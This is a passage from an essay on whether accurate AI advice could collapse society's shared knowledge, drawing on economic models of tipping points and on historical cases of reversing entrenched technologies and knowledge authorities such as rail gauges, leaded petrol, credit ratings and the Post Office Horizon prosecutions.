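Whether this can trap a society depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for learning falls by 1%. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third. When very little knowledge is left, the effort needed to maintain the stock is proportional to *X*², whereas the reward for learning is proportional to √*X*. If the elasticity is ε, people's actual effort is proportional to *X* to the power ε/2. When ε exceeds 4, this shrinks faster than *X*² as knowledge disappears, so people put in too little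 effort to maintain what is left.

With an elasticity below 4, AI lowers the stock of knowledge, but removing AI restores the old level from any starting point above zero. With an elasticity above 4, there are three steady states as long as AI is not too accurate: a high level of knowledge, zero knowledge, and an unstable level between them that acts as the tipping point. A stock just above the tipping point grows towards the high level, and one just below it declines to zero.

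As AI becomes more accurate, the high state falls and the tipping point rises. They meet at a level of accuracy that Acemoglu and colleagues call the complete-collapse threshold. Above it, knowledge declines to zero whatever its starting level. A small improvement in AI near the threshold can therefore cause a very large loss of knowledge in the long run.

### Withdrawing AI too late or only in part

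A simplified version with numbers shows why removing AI may not undo the damage. It sets the elasticity at 5 and Σ² at 0.1, and combines the other influences on effort, including AI, in a single number *A*:

*X*′ = 1 / (0.1 + 1/(*X* + *A*·*G*(*X*)⁵)), where *G*(*X*) = 2Φ(√*X*) − 1

*G*(*X*) is the probability that an estimate based on general knowledge is close enough to be useful, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *A* is 1 without AI and falls as AI becomes more accurate. The simplification ignores the way a person's own effort reduces the value of further effort, but it keeps the three steady states. The last two columns show what happens to a society whose stock has already fallen to 0.25 or 0.10:

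| *A* | Tipping point | High state | From 0.25 | From 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 0.12 | 1.67 | Recovers | Collapses |
| 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.87 | Collapses | Collapses |
| Below about 0.69 | None | None | Collapses | Collapses |

Suppose AI becomes accurate enough to push *A* below 0.69, and the stock of knowledge starts to fall from 1.67. If the government acts early enough, a restriction on AI that raises *A* to 0.72 will stabilise the stock at 0.87. If it waits until the stock falls to 0.25, the same restriction will fail, and only removing AI will work. By the time the stock reaches 0.10, even removing AI will not stop the decline.

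How long a society can wait depends on how quickly its knowledge becomes outdated. If people stopped learning entirely, the stock in this example would fall below 0.35 after 23 periods and below 0.12 after nearly 80. Between those two points, for more than 50 periods, complete withdrawal would work but the partial restriction would not. A period in the model is one cohort of decision-makers and has no fixed length in years. A government would also need to know where the tipping point was, and nobody has measured it.

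### A moratorium followed by a cap

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator add random noise to AI recommendations so that people still have a reason to learn. The regulator would first suppress the recommendations completely until general knowledge had recovered, then allow them again but permanently cap their accuracy at the level that made people best off in the long run. In most versions of the model, some AI is better than none, because accurate advice helps people immediately and the loss of general knowledge outweighs that benefit only beyond a certain point.

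The moratorium works only if the remaining stock of general knowledge is above the tipping point that applies without AI, which is 0.12 in the example. A summary from the MIT Stone Center, which issued the working paper, describes a two-phase policy as necessary in general, but according to the paper, a society that still has enough general knowledge can skip the moratorium and go straight to the cap.

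The proof that this policy is best also leaves out the harm done during the moratorium. It ranks policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so temporary losses, such as worse diagnoses for patients, don't affect the ranking.

The cap would leave little room for error. In a very large community with an elasticity of 5, the best level of accuracy is about 83% of the complete-collapse threshold. A regulator who overestimated that threshold by 25% would set the cap above it and cause the collapse the policy was meant to prevent.

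In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) think the remedy is politically infeasible. No developer has a reason to make its product worse, and a company or country that did so alone would lose ground to its rivals. Accuracy also has many dimensions, so an international agreement would be hard to write and verify. They accept that rules for a single profession might work, since some professions already restrict how people may give advice.

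They prefer to improve how people pool what they learn. In the model, a larger sharing community lowers the tipping point and makes complete collapse less likely. But the gains diminish. In large communities, the threshold rises by about the same amount each time the community grows tenfold, so better sharing alone might not keep up with rapidly improving AI.

### Doubts about the collapse model

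Nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends. In the simplified example, complete collapse follows if AI reduces the reward for learning by only about 7%, because an elasticity of 5 turns this into a drop of nearly a third in effort. Some people may respond that strongly, but Kallel and El Louadi expect large differences between occupations. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and can be held liable for mistakes. People doing unsupervised work purely for the result may give up learning much more readily. An average across occupations could hide a collapse in one field if others stayed healthy.

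The critical value of 4 also depends on details of the model. Kallel and El Louadi sketch a version in which a fixed proportion of knowledge becomes outdated each period. If the reward for learning still varied with √*X*, the critical value would be 2. Acemoglu and colleagues consider an extension in which doubling someone's effort need not double her contribution to general knowledge. If it raised the contribution by only about 41%, the critical value would be 8. So an estimate of 5 or 6 would not settle whether a real profession was at risk.

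To estimate the elasticity, Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams or firms that receive AI assistants at different times, and tracking how much their members contribute to public repositories and documentation. They acknowledge that such a study would capture the short-run response, whereas collapse depends on the long-run response, when norms and institutions may have changed. People might also put the effort they save on one task into harder problems that produce more public knowledge, in which case the central mechanism would fail.

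They consider a different prediction the model's most distinctive, that AI's recommendations will get worse in fields past the tipping point. This would be a poor test of the original equations, which treat AI's accuracy as fixed, so an AI system could keep giving excellent advice about individual cases while general knowledge disappeared.

Other models have tipping points for different reasons. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) models the relationship between reasoning ability and accumulated knowledge. Under some conditions, the stable healthy state disappears if reasoning contributes too little to knowledge, but the paper stresses that irreversible decline caused by AI remains a hypothesis. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) models a shared archive to which both humans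 and AI contribute, with moderators who decide how much AI text to admit. Depending on the settings, the archive can grow healthily, oscillate or deteriorate. When Nettasinghe and Zhao fitted the model to Wikipedia, they found that AI additions rose after ChatGPT's release while human contributions fell. This matches one of the model's patterns but doesn't show whether human contributions would return if the AI text stopped.

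A more basic objection is that the model assumes AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call this the model's most vulnerable assumption, because AI can produce such knowledge itself. They cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. AI may also help a developer turn a private fix into public documentation, so that less human effort produces more shared knowledge.

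Acemoglu and colleagues make that assumption only in their basic model. In an extension, AI adds a constant amount of general knowledge each period, so the stock of general knowledge can no longer fall to zero, although it may settle at a low level. They expect such contributions mainly where a computer can check the answer, as in games or formal proofs. The extension keeps AI's contribution constant even as its advice becomes more accurate, which the critics dispute. If the contribution grew with accuracy, better AI could increase the stock.

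People can supply knowledge in the same steady way. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins points out that everyone in the model is the same age and learns for the same private reward. Real societies also have older experts who teach, check and preserve knowledge because they care about their apprentices or their reputations. Those motives remain even when AI solves individual cases. Robbins argues that even a few such experts would change the result, because some new knowledge would keep arriving after everyone else had stopped learning.

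The simplified example supports this. If experts or AI add 0.001 to the stock in each period, about 0.3% of what ordinary learners add in the high state without AI, knowledge still falls from 1.67 to about 0.18 when AI pushes *A* down to 0.6. But it stops there, and it recovers if the government removes AI or even just restricts it enough to raise *A* to 0.72. The small inflow makes the decline reversible, though a much smaller one would not be enough for the partial restriction to work. The minimum inflow needed depends on the numbers chosen for the example.

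This protection could run out. Today's older experts acquired their judgement by working through cases that AI may now handle for beginners. If younger people never get that practice, there will be fewer experts to replace those who retire, and the inflow will shrink. Robbins proposes creating senior posts for checking AI-generated knowledge. This would preserve the inflow for a while, but not beyond the current generation unless someone also trained their successors.

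## Historical attempts to reverse entrenched technologies

Past attempts are evidence of how often societies manage to leave a system they have come to depend on, which formal models cannot show. Of five well-known attempts, three succeeded, one mostly failed, and historians dispute what happened in the fifth. Much of the difference depended on who had to switch at the same time, what could replace the old system, and who paid.

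### The southern railways in 1886

On the evening of 30 May 1886, railways across the American South stopped their trains. Over the next day and a half, workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. This changed the gauge, the distance between the rails, from 5 feet to 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the national standard of 4 feet 8½ inches for trains to run on both.

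The southern gauge had become a costly exception. About three-quarters of the track in the South was not on a standard gauge, compared with about 5% in other regions. At the border, steam hoists lifted each car off its wheels and lowered it onto another set, so the railways kept yards full of spare wheels. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, explains why no company could easily fix the problem alone. A line on the northern edge converting alone would only have moved the break in gauge from one end of its track to the other, and an interior line would have cut itself off from its neighbours.

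The companies could act together because most of them belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which fixed freight rates. Its members agreed in July 1885 to convert and began detailed planning the following February. Gross puts the total cost at $1.2 million or more. *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* estimates $150 a mile, which would bring the total to nearly $2 million. Conversion was cheap by either estimate because most of the cost of building a railway went into the roadbed, which did not need to change. One company spent about 1.6 times as much on conversion as breaks in gauge had directly cost it in a year.

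The railways paid and kept the gains. On the shortest route in Gross's data, rail freight rose by about half and steamship freight fell by about 30%, but the cartel did not lower its prices.

Gross suspects that without collusion or mergers, the change might not have happened when it did or on the same scale. Railways elsewhere converted by other means, though. The Pennsylvania Railroad leased lines in Ohio and New Jersey and converted them itself. The Erie laid a third rail along its main route so that its broad-gauge locomotives could keep running until they wore out. Even in the South, a few lines had switched from 1881 onwards, which put their competitors at a disadvantage. A cartel was one of several arrangements that made a company take its neighbours into account.

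The track gauge that became standard on North American railways was probably not the best one. According to *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*, most railway engineers today would prefer a wider track, though only by a small margin. The American South gave up a wider gauge to get better connections.

### Sweden in 1967

Sweden, with 8 million people and 2 million motor vehicles, switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. The cost estimates in Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* show that left-hand driving became more expensive to reverse over time. They put the cost of switching at about 16 million kronor for 1943, 27 million for 1946, 215 million for 1959 and over 600 million ($120 million) for 1967. Inflation accounts for some of the increase, but between 1959 and 1967 Swedish prices rose far less than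 the estimated cost. The longer Sweden waited, the more vehicles, signs and junctions it had to convert.

Most Swedes who expressed a view wanted to keep driving on the left, so the practice was not locked in. In a non-binding referendum in 1955, 83% voted against switching to the right, on a turnout of 53%, according to MDWiki's *1955 Swedish driving side referendum*. Parliament approved the switch anyway in May 1963, by almost six to one. Sweden's neighbours drove on the right, and planners expected border traffic to grow from 1.5 million vehicles in 1955 to at least 15 million in 1970.

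Sweden couldn't switch from driving on the left to driving on the right gradually, but the government gave four years' notice, which saved a good deal of money. Bus companies bought 4,020 new vehicles, but more than half of them replaced buses that were due for retirement, and only about 1,000 buses left service a year or more early. Road crews painted white markings for the new system while drivers still followed the yellow ones. In simulations, people who drove on the left, then on the right, then on the left again made more mistakes than people who had never tried the right, so the planners advised against training drivers in advance. Traffic stopped for five hours in most of the country and for up to 28 in Stockholm. Vehicle owners paid for nearly all of the switch through a special tax.

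When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, almost all its cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which suits that side of the road. After the switch, Sweden and other European countries had the same kind of car on the same side of the road. In *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, Roesel (2017) built a combination of those countries whose accident figures matched Sweden's after 1967, then measured how far Sweden's had differed from it before. The switch appears to have cut the risk of accidents, injuries and deaths by about 30%. Switching earlier would have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966.

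The raw figures are harder to interpret. Popular Science reports 1,313 road deaths in 1965 and 1,077 in 1967, but Swedes drove on the right for only the last four months of 1967. During that time, speed limits were lower and volunteers helped people at busy crossings. Total deaths later gradually rose again, although deaths per car kept falling.

Two months after the change, 57% of Swedes favoured it and 20% opposed it. Baldwin wondered whether this was only acceptance of the inevitable.

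### Lead in petrol, 1971 to 2021

Removing lead from petrol took far longer, although it didn't require everyone to change on the same day. Refiners had added lead since the 1920s because it was a cheap way to raise octane, the resistance to premature ignition that powerful engines need. By the 1970s almost all petrol contained lead, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

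Fear of poisoning prompted some of the rules against leaded petrol, but changes in car technology drove much of the shift to unleaded. In April 1970 the Japanese press reported high levels of lead in the blood of people living near a busy Tokyo junction, and the following March the cabinet cut the amount of lead allowed in petrol by more than three-quarters. LEAD Action News, which dates the limit to July 1971, says it may have been the first in any country. But Umeda (2022), in *The History of the Elimination of Leaded Gasoline*, found that the industry ministry and carmakers had already turned towards unleaded petrol that February. They expected stricter exhaust standards in the United States, and the technology they chose to meet them required unleaded petrol.

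The American phase-out of leaded petrol worked in a similar way. From the 1975 model year, new cars came with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases but are destroyed by lead. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol and carmakers to fit fuel inlets that accepted only the unleaded nozzle. Drivers therefore switched fuel when they bought their next car. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, attribute the eventual decline of leaded petrol largely to this turnover of cars.

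Refiners also had to find octane elsewhere. In the final stage, other additives supplied about a third of the lost octane. Isomerization, a refinery process that rearranges the molecules in petrol, supplied around 40%, and other processes supplied most of the rest. This equipment was expensive for small refineries, so from 1982 the EPA let companies that used less lead than the rules allowed sell the difference to others. The Hamilton Project's *A US Cap and Trade System to Address Global Climate Change Appendix* (2023) reports an EPA estimate that trading and the right to save unused allowances cut costs by about 20%, or $250 million a year. Newell and Rogers think this flexibility probably also led to more violations.

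Investment in new equipment also gave refiners a reason to defend lead regulation. In 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the lead rules, which was widely expected to weaken them. In *Leading the Charge*, Loeb describes how refiners who had fought regulation since the 1920s opposed repeal. Several large firms had already bought the equipment to make petrol with less lead, and weaker rules would have helped competitors who had not. The EPA tightened the standards in October 1982. By 1986 leaded petrol could contain only a tenth of a gram of lead per gallon, and a complete ban followed in 1996.

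Drivers paid part of the cost of phasing out leaded petrol. Probe International (2011), a campaign group, puts the average premium for unleaded petrol in North America at 2.1 US cents a litre, about half what Canadian economists had forecast. The price difference had nearly disappeared by 1990, though by then American leaded petrol contained so little lead that it was hardly cheaper to make.

Germany relied more on taxes. Its limits on lead in gasoline took effect in 1972 and 1976, and refiners who could not meet them in time had to pay a charge on each litre. Germany later promoted cleaner cars with generous tax relief. In *Historical review of European gasoline lead content regulations*, Hagner (1999) cites modifications costing 450 to 750 marks that saved some owners 911 marks in tax and others 1,638. France held back, partly because its carmakers exported small cars and feared the extra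 cost would price those cars out of the market.

Poorer countries were late to phase out leaded petrol. UNEP counts 117 countries that still used it in 2002, when the agency began a campaign that included technical help and investment in refineries. The last filling stations to sell it, in Algeria, stopped in July 2021, half a century after Japan and Germany introduced the first limits.

After the supply of lead stopped, children's blood lead fell quickly, but concentrations in soils and sediments remain high, according to the European Environment Agency. AI text in archives poses a similar problem, because it would remain even if no more were produced.

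### American metric conversion after 1975

The United States tried to adopt the metric system voluntarily. The Metric Conversion Act, which President Ford signed in December 1975, created a board to coordinate the change but set no deadline and gave the board no power to compel anyone. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, pointed out in *Getting a Better Understanding of the Metric System* (1978) that national policy did not even prefer metric units to customary ones. The metric system was known to work, since most of the world already used it. Australia, which had set conversion dates for each industry, had replaced its road signs in about a month in 1974.

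Each firm had to pay for its own conversion to metric, so most had good reason to wait. A machine shop that bought metric tools in 1976 would still have needed its old ones for customers who had not converted, and the first shops to convert would have had to keep both sets the longest. Federal highway officials proposed metric road signs in 1977 but withdrew the plan when the public objected. President Reagan disbanded the U.S. Metric Board in 1982.

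Some American industries did convert to the metric system. General Motors and other large carmakers, which built and sold cars abroad, could tell their suppliers to convert, much as the Pennsylvania Railroad could convert lines that it controlled. Wine and spirits converted completely because the Treasury required metric bottle sizes, from 1979 for wine and 1980 for spirits. So even within a voluntary programme, conversion went furthest where a large buyer or a regulator could require other companies to convert. In 1988 Congress declared the metric system the preferred one for trade and told federal agencies to use it, but Americans still measure road distances in miles and buy meat by the pound.

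### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, described the most famous case of a society giving up a technology. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths soon copied them, and within a few decades armies were using them by the thousand. Perrin thought Japan then had more guns than any country in Europe. After 1600 the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who had ended a long period of civil war, restricted manufacture to a few places and required a licence for each order. As orders fell, Perrin wrote, gunsmiths went back to making swords, and guns played little part in Japanese life until American warships arrived in 1853.

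Perrin gave several reasons for Japan's turn away from firearms. The warrior class was large and disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a swordsman. The sword had more symbolic value than any gun. Japan was also hard to invade, so its rulers could neglect firearms without being conquered. If Perrin was right, this was a restoration that lasted two centuries.

Historians of Japan dispute much of the claim that the country gave up guns in the Tokugawa period. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) showed that guns were common in the countryside throughout the period. Farmers kept them, often with official permission, to shoot or scare off the boar and deer that ate their crops. Lords still kept gunners, and samurai still studied gunnery. But after the government put down a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, Japan had no large battles for more than two hundred years,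 so people had little reason to buy or improve weapons.

Perrin's account is partly right. The shoguns controlled the manufacture of firearms, and Japanese military firearms fell behind European ones. But the shoguns were limiting who could have guns and what for, under unusually peaceful conditions. When those conditions ended in the 1850s, Japan rearmed quickly.

### Common dates, mandates and voluntary change

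| Case | Who had to change | Who paid | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern gauge | All connected railways, together | The railways | Under a year | Same railways, new gauge |
| Swedish traffic | Every road user, together | Vehicle owners | Four years from the vote | Same roads and cars, new rule |
| Leaded petrol | Refiners, carmakers and filling stations, in stages | Drivers, refiners and some taxpayers | 50 years worldwide | Same fuel, new sources of octane |
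| US metric units | Firms, suppliers and customers, in any order | Each firm for itself | Board closed after seven | Both systems in use |
| Japanese guns | Gunsmiths, lords and villages | Unclear | Disputed | Controlled, still in use |

In the three clear successes, people kept the larger system and replaced a part of it or changed a rule. Southerners kept their railways, and Swedes kept driving. Removing lead from petrol comes closest to a restoration, since petrol had once been lead-free, but refiners reached high octane by new methods, so nobody had to accept the weaker engines of 1920. Whether these changes count as corrections or as changes of supplier depends on how the system is defined. Removing lead corrected petrol, but it also replaced the companies that made lead additives. Only the Japanese case Perrin describes would be a large-scale restoration, and it has the weakest evidence.

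A common date for switching works best when the old and new systems cannot operate side by side. Once all the other drivers in Sweden had moved to the right, no one wanted to stay on the left, so the rule needed little enforcement. The southern railways needed no law at all. When the two systems can coexist, a change is easier to begin but also easier to leave unfinished. Each refiner could keep profiting from lead whatever the others did, so regulators had to keep up the pressure for decades. Similarly, a country can use metric and older units together indefinitely.

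The successful conversions also had an often overlooked head start, because people had already done part of the work for other reasons. Swedish cars already had their steering wheels on the side suited to driving on the right. Southern railways could keep their roadbeds, and several big refiners owned the necessary equipment before the strictest limits took effect. American metric conversion had some head start in science and medicine, but very little in shops, on roads or in home kitchens.

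### Reversals that failed and were forgotten

People remember these cases partly because they succeeded, so a pattern drawn from them may make the methods used look more effective than they are. One way to check this is to look for attempts that had the same advantages but failed.

Leaded petrol spread around the world despite early attempts to stop it. In October 1924, five workers died at a New Jersey plant that made the lead additive, and 35 of the other 44 showed serious symptoms of poisoning. Umeda reports that New York City banned leaded petrol for more than three years, many states and towns banned it for shorter periods, and in 1925 production stopped for over nine months before resuming. Newell and Rogers say refiners used lead partly because people were ignorant of its dangers, but the bans show that some people recognised them almost at once. Alcohol could also raise octane, at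 a higher price. The country therefore had a warning, a substitute and local governments willing to act at the early stage when Collingridge expected control to be easiest. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, the New York Times called the ordinance the first of its kind, although the paper had reported on the bans of the 1920s.

Incompatible railway gauges have persisted even where governments could coordinate a change. Puffert, in *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History*, notes that breaks of gauge still burden commerce within India and Australia. Both countries have had national governments that could set a date for conversion and knew what the breaks cost. The ability to coordinate is evidently not enough when the track is expensive to convert or the gains are too small. Britain and Ireland still drive on the left, and as islands they have had less to gain from matching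 the continent than Sweden did.

As late as 1960, Sweden's attempt to switch to driving on the right would have been classed as a failure, alongside the American attempt to adopt metric units. A bill to switch had reached parliament by the late 1920s, and voters rejected the change in a 1955 referendum that seemed decisive. Sweden already had the same alternative available and the same kind of government, and switching would have cost much less than it later did. The main changes by 1963 were more traffic across the border and more pressure from neighbouring countries. The American attempt may also eventually succeed.

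## Historical attempts to remove entrenched authorities over knowledge

It is harder to tell when an authority over knowledge has gone wrong than when two railway gauges do not match. Anyone can measure the gauges with a ruler, but people use the authority itself to decide what is true or good. For example, a bank that judges bonds only by their credit ratings will not notice when the ratings are too high.

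An entrenched authority over knowledge can have a legal privilege, which is a rule that makes people use or accept its judgement. People may also rely on it in practice because it saves them work or because everyone they deal with consults it. A government can abolish the privilege by changing the rule, but people may keep relying on the authority, and credit ratings are the clearest example of this.

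### Press licensing in England

Under an act of 1662, most books printed in England needed a licenser's approval, and the publisher also had to enter them in the register of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. The guild helped police the system, which made enforcement cheap for the government. The act also protected the monopolies of the guild's members, which gave the guild a reason to defend censorship. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, this was the last time the law formally tied censorship to the guild's economic interests.

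But the act was temporary. It lapsed in 1679, and Parliament revived it in 1685 for seven years and renewed it in 1693. In 1695 the House of Commons left it out of a bill to continue various expiring laws, and the Lords put it back. On 17 April the Commons approved eighteen reasons for rejecting the Lords' change. British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11* prints them in full.

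Hardly any of the Commons' eighteen objections to the Licensing Act defend free expression. The Commons complained that the act had not served its purpose, since it set no penalty for printing sedition but punished people heavily for matters that concerned neither church nor state. The Stationers had monopolised most of the classical authors, so scholars paid "extravagant" prices for faulty editions and could not import better ones. Importers had to wait for a bishop's expert to inspect their crates, and wet books might rot in the meantime. A blacksmith who made ironwork for a printing press without telling the guild risked a £5 fine, even if he did not know what the iron was for. One objection that did concern opinion was that the act banned "offensive" books without defining them. The Commons remarked that if James II had kept his throne, books against Catholicism would have counted as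 offensive.

The philosopher John Locke had helped prepare the case against the law with a memorandum in 1694. According to EBSCO, he went through the law point by point instead of arguing for an abstract freedom of the press. Locke was a friend of Edward Clarke, who presented the Commons' reasons.

The expiry date mattered because the two houses disagreed. If the act had been permanent, the Lords could have kept it by voting down a repeal. Because it was about to expire, the Commons could end it alone by refusing to renew it. The king assented to the bill five days later, without the printing act.

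Such dates don't guarantee that a law will end for good. The 1679 lapse lasted only six years, and Parliament then renewed the act twice. But the renewals gave opponents a regular occasion to complain, and EBSCO reports that more of them did so each time. It also helped that nobody had to build anything before licensing could end, because printers could keep working without approval.

New newspapers quickly appeared in London after licensing ended, with three starting in 1695 and the first successful daily following in 1702. The historian Macaulay later thought that the end of licensing had done more for civilisation than Magna Carta. According to Gardner's *Liberty, Licence and Leveson*, it puzzled him that people at the time had barely noticed the change.

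The government could no longer stop a book in advance, but it could still prosecute the author afterwards for seditious libel, as it did with Daniel Defoe over a pamphlet of 1702, according to Literary Encyclopedia's *Lapse of the Licensing Act* (2005). The Stationers' guild lobbied for new protection and in 1710 got the Statute of Anne, the first copyright act. The act restored only part of what the guild had lost, since the new rights went to authors or to those who bought their work, lasted for limited terms, and came without the censorship.

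Licensing ended so completely because it depended almost entirely on compulsion, and according to Gale, the government had not enforced the act strictly. Readers did not choose books by the licenser's approval, and no one kept asking for it once the law stopped requiring it. An AI answer service is in nearly the opposite position, because its users mostly chose it and few of them would notice the repeal of a law that favoured it.

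### Credit ratings after Dodd-Frank

A credit rating is an agency's grade of how likely a borrower is to repay. American bank regulators gave ratings legal force in the 1930s, when they barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote the ratings of "nationally recognized" agencies into its capital rules for brokers, and other regulators copied this approach. A company that wanted to sell bonds to regulated buyers then needed a rating from a recognised agency, whatever those buyers thought of it. The law professor Frank Partnoy argued that the agencies were in effect selling a regulatory licence as well as an opinion.

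Credit rating agencies gave their highest grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Congress responded in 2010 with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave every federal agency a year to review its rules. Each agency then had to replace references to credit ratings with its own standard. The replacement took much longer than Congress had intended. The main regulator of national banks finished in 2012, but the SEC did not change its rule for money market funds until 2015 and was still deleting references in 2023.

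Under the new banking rule, a bank must decide for itself whether a borrower has adequate capacity to pay, though it may still consult ratings. A small bank with two people choosing its bonds cannot investigate several hundred issuers, so the rating remains the obvious place to start, and the bank probably often looks no further.

According to the SEC's annual reports, the share of outstanding ratings issued by Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch fell only slightly, from about 97% around 2010 to about 95% a decade later. Government bonds dominate that count, so it understates the change in some parts of the market. In asset-backed securities, for example, smaller agencies such as DBRS and Kroll won a good deal of business. Market share also does not measure how much investors rely on ratings, which could stay the same even if ten agencies divided the market equally.

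Two practices are stronger evidence of how entrenched the agencies are. Bloomberg's widely used American bond indices select bonds by the middle rating from the same three agencies, and funds that track the indices buy accordingly, though no regulator requires this. In March 2020, when the Federal Reserve set up an emergency programme to buy corporate debt, it required most companies to have an investment-grade rating from a major agency. Section 939A did not apply because it covers regulations, not the terms of a lending programme. The Fed needed a test that it could apply to hundreds of companies within weeks, and ten years of reform had not produced an alternative to ratings.

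Congress removed most of the privileged status that credit ratings had in federal rules, but this reduced reliance on them very little. The reform may still have been worthwhile, since a bank can no longer defend a reckless purchase just by pointing to the investment's rating. But the substitute it offered was each bank's own judgement, which costs more than a rating and is harder for other parties to a deal to check.

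### The journal impact factor

The impact factor never had much legal privilege that could be taken away. A journal's impact factor for 2025 is the number of citations in 2025 to what it published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of articles it published in those two years. A journal with 100 articles and 400 citations scores 4. If one famous article received 300 of the citations, the other 99 averaged about one each, so readers can learn almost nothing about any of them from the score.

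Eugene Garfield, who founded a citation-indexing company, devised the journal impact factor to help choose journals for the index. Universities later used it to judge researchers. A committee with 200 applicants cannot read all their papers, but it can quickly see which journals published them. A scientist who considers the number meaningless still has to worry about the next committee, so she sends her best work to high-scoring journals, which helps keep their scores high.

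Editors and publishers who met in San Francisco in December 2012 drew up the Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which asks institutions not to use journal-based measures as a substitute for judging an individual's work. Well over 20,000 people and organisations have signed it. Britain's national research assessment requires its panels to ignore impact factors, and Chinese ministries acted to curb crude publication counting in 2020. A European-led agreement of 2022 commits hundreds of organisations to abandoning inappropriate uses of such metrics.

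It is harder to tell how much committees have changed. In *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure evaluations* (2019), McKiernan and colleagues examined documents from 129 American and Canadian universities. Among the research-intensive universities, 40% mentioned the impact factor or a closely related term, and most of the universities that mentioned it supported its use. The study, published six years after DORA, covered only one point in time, so it cannot show whether the share was falling. It also covered only written rules, and committee members can look up a journal's score even if no document mentions it.

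When Utrecht University announced in 2021 that it would stop using the impact factor in hiring and promotion, more than 150 Dutch academics signed a letter in protest. They feared that vaguer criteria would make decisions more arbitrary and put young Dutch researchers at a disadvantage abroad. A committee that prefers its friends may also find it easier to reject an outsider when it judges candidates by narrative CVs instead of a metric, even a crude one.

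The journal *eLife*, an early supporter of DORA, stopped issuing accept-or-reject decisions after peer review and began publishing the reviews alongside the papers. In late 2024, Clarivate, the company that now calculates the impact factor, responded by withdrawing the journal's score. Authors whose employers counted only journals with a score then had a good reason to publish elsewhere, even if they liked the new system. The southern railways also stood to lose by switching alone before 1886, but only a few dozen companies had to agree on a date. Research assessment involves thousands of universities and funders in countries that compete for staff.

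### The presumption that computers work correctly

English courts once required proof that a computer was reliable. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party relying on a computer-produced document had to show that there was no reasonable ground to think misuse had made it inaccurate, and that either the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected the contents. In 1997 the Law Commission, the official adviser on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it, and Parliament did so in 1999. From 2000 the courts presumed, in the words of the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that "the computer is always right" unless someone produced evidence that it had not worked correctly.

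The Post Office had argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. At the time, it was introducing Horizon, an accounting system for its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office could privately prosecute the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. The Post Office knew of bugs that a subpostmaster could not have seen on the screen, and it did not disclose them. A defendant could rebut the presumption only with evidence of a fault, and the Post Office held that evidence.

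According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. Convictions rose from about eight a year to more than 50. (Solicitors Journal gives a total of over 700, probably because it leaves out cases that other bodies prosecuted.) We can't tell how much of the rise the legal presumption caused, because it was introduced at almost the same time as Horizon.

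Capture, a program that some Post Office branches used before Horizon, offers a better test. It was in use in the 1990s, when section 69 still required proof that a computer was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Lord Beamish, who helped to expose Capture's faults, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that there were probably fewer than 30 Capture cases. He said the first was going to the Court of Appeal, with the Post Office opposing it. If Capture's faults led to wrongful convictions in the 1990s, section 69 had not prevented them. The House of Lords, then the highest court, had ruled in 1993 that someone who knew only the computer's routine use could supply the required proof, without being a computer expert.

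Lawyers seem to have rarely used the presumption. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted it in a subpostmaster's case. The presumption may still have had an effect, by discouraging defendants from raising a point they would then have to prove. But Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, did challenge Horizon's reliability at her trial in 2010. Her lawyers called a computer expert, and the prosecution called an engineer from Fujitsu, the company that had built Horizon. The jury convicted her. Jurors trusted the system because the people who ran it said it was sound. Repealing the presumption would not by itself have changed that, but a properly enforced duty to disclose known bugs might have.

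The subpostmasters' convictions have been easier to undo than the legal presumption that computers work correctly. Subpostmasters won their group lawsuit in 2019, and the Court of Appeal began overturning convictions in large numbers in 2021. In May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute but left the presumption in place.

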